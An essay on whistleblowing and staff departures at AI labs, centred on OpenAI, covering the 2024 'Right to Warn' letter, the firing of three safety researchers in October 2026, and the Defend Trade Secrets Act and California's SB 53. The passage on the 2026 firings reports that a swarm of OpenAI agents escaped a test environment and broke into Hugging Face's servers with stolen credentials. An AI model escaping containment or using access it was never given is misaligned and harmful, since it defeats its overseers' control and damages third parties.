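In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted in full. They asked companies to drop such agreements, set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not punish employees who went public after those channels had failed. They accepted that companies should still be able to protect trade secrets. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI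 insiders' call* (2024). In a letter posted by Senator Schatz's office, a group of senators later pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether it followed such policies itself.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter's signatories for calling the company reckless but offering few details. This is a fair objection to the letter as evidence. But secrecy weakens public warnings even when it doesn't prevent them, because people who are allowed to criticize an employer but not to reveal its confidential information can often make only general claims, which outsiders cannot check.

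Two other former employees described pressure inside the company. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for advanced AI, wrote when he resigned in October 2024 that the company had increasingly limited what he could publish, according to Fortune (2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, who published his argument for stricter secrecy after OpenAI fired him, said he received a formal warning for sending the board a memo on weak security, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI accused him of leaking, but he said he had only sent three outside researchers a planning document with sensitive details removed. His case shows that someone can want much tighter security and still clash with an employer over what counts as a leak.

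### The firings of October 2026

A similar dispute followed two years later. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was its technical contact. At the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and not only in dealing with outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared a memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the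 recommendations the three had made since their dismissal, including continued work with outside auditors.

Their own explanations differ from one another:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
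- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. He had been working on an agreement among companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared.
- Wang said the reason given was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove it. She reported the mistake within minutes.

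Press accounts give a more specific reason for the firings. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the company suspected them of leaking model designs, and mentions the earlier arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

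Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for privacy. But they also delete the record that could have cleared the researchers. Redwood Research had helped examine OpenAI's internal records with the company's permission, so some contact between their staff was legitimate. The dispute is over what else, if anything, the researchers told Greenblatt, and OpenAI has published no evidence on that.

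In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two co-authors, one of them a former employee of a leading laboratory, argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for doing so. This assumes that the promise covered what the researchers shared, which OpenAI denies. The article is more persuasive in arguing that, under voluntary oversight, the company decides both what evaluators may see and which employees have said too much.

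The firings could silence other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. People who do not know which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid talking to evaluators at all. The three therefore asked for written rules on working with outside organizations, which would protect honest employees and make a real leak easier to prove. Such rules would be hard to write where a safety concern and a trade secret overlap. For example, a researcher may have to describe a new model design to explain why it makes reasoning harder to monitor.

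Internal warnings have also failed. In an October 29 letter, 20 House Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

### What whistleblower law covers

Two laws may protect an AI researcher in California who wants to report a danger. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 includes an immunity for whistleblowers. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, has protected some employees of their developers since January 2026.

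| | Defend Trade Secrets Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any individual | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Whom they can tell | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court in a sealed filing | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem |
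| What they can report | A suspected violation of law | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| Effect | No liability under federal or state trade secret law | No retaliation, and no company rule or contract that prevents the report |

The federal immunity does not stop an employer from firing someone, and it does not excuse breaking into files that the employee had no right to open. A person may have to prove that the immunity applies. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's suit against Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer, because nobody had yet established what he took or why. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

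The federal immunity's largest gap for AI is that it requires a suspected violation of law, while a company can lawfully do many dangerous things with AI. SB 53 partly fills this gap, but its threshold is high. A "catastrophic risk" means a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed causes, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. The definition would not cover chatbots that harm teenagers one at a time.

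SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This could help someone in Balesni's position who had reported a catastrophic danger to a manager.

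Neither law protects someone who gives confidential information to METR, a journalist or the public. The three researchers, whom the House Democrats called "apparent whistleblowers", mostly describe doing assigned work with outsiders, which these laws do not cover. SB 53 also does not protect engineers outside the safety teams. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report lawbreaking, but it does not apply to employers' actions against those who reveal trade secrets.

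### Leaving as a form of pressure

Employees who cannot safely speak up can still resign, and supporters of free movement argue that this gives laboratories a reason to be careful. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that alarms them should lose them to more careful competitors. SignalFire's figures on engineers leaving OpenAI for Anthropic fit this argument, though pay and career prospects could also explain them.

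OpenAI dropped its exit agreements while it was losing Leike and other senior researchers, but the publicity alone might have led it to do so. Fortune reported in 2025 that former employees had also filed a brief against OpenAI's plan to free itself from nonprofit control. That May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the plan, were also pressing the company.

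In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and their influence restored him within five days. This was the strongest show of the power staff have when they threaten to leave, and it did not favor caution. How much such threats make a laboratory safer depends on what most of its staff care about, including the value of their shares.

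### Departures that drain and accelerate

The opposite worry is that the people most concerned about safety leave first. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The Next Web listed three OpenAI safety teams that closed between May 2024 and February 2026, two of them after their leaders resigned.

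Closing a team does not necessarily end its work, since members may continue it elsewhere in the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), the August 2026 departures, which included OpenAI's head of safety, had more to do with strategy than with the general movement of AI talent. Many of those who left OpenAI in 2024 joined Anthropic, so the field kept their skills, but OpenAI had fewer experienced people to examine its models or object to a release.

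These departures hurt safety only if the people who left would have had influence by staying, for example by stopping a bad release. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests that he no longer thought he had much influence.

Where researchers go also affects the race between laboratories. Anthropic's founders brought their experience with GPT-3 to what became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up competition. According to later press accounts, rumors of it helped persuade OpenAI to release ChatGPT that November. If so, a company founded out of concern for safety sped up the race before releasing a product. Anthropic also gave the industry a safety policy to copy, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

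Leaving to found a new laboratory, as Anthropic's founders did, would be harder now because of the cost of computing power. Fortune (2026) noted that new laboratories may struggle to get the chips they need, in an article on staff who left Thinking Machines, the startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Most researchers who want to keep working on the largest models must therefore join an existing competitor, which then gets whatever else they know.

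People who join an evaluator, a government institute or a nonprofit avoid this problem. Brundage chose nonprofit work because companies' warnings are easily dismissed as hype. People in these roles can criticize several laboratories without helping any of them train a better model, but those outside government have the least legal protection when they need to discuss confidential details.
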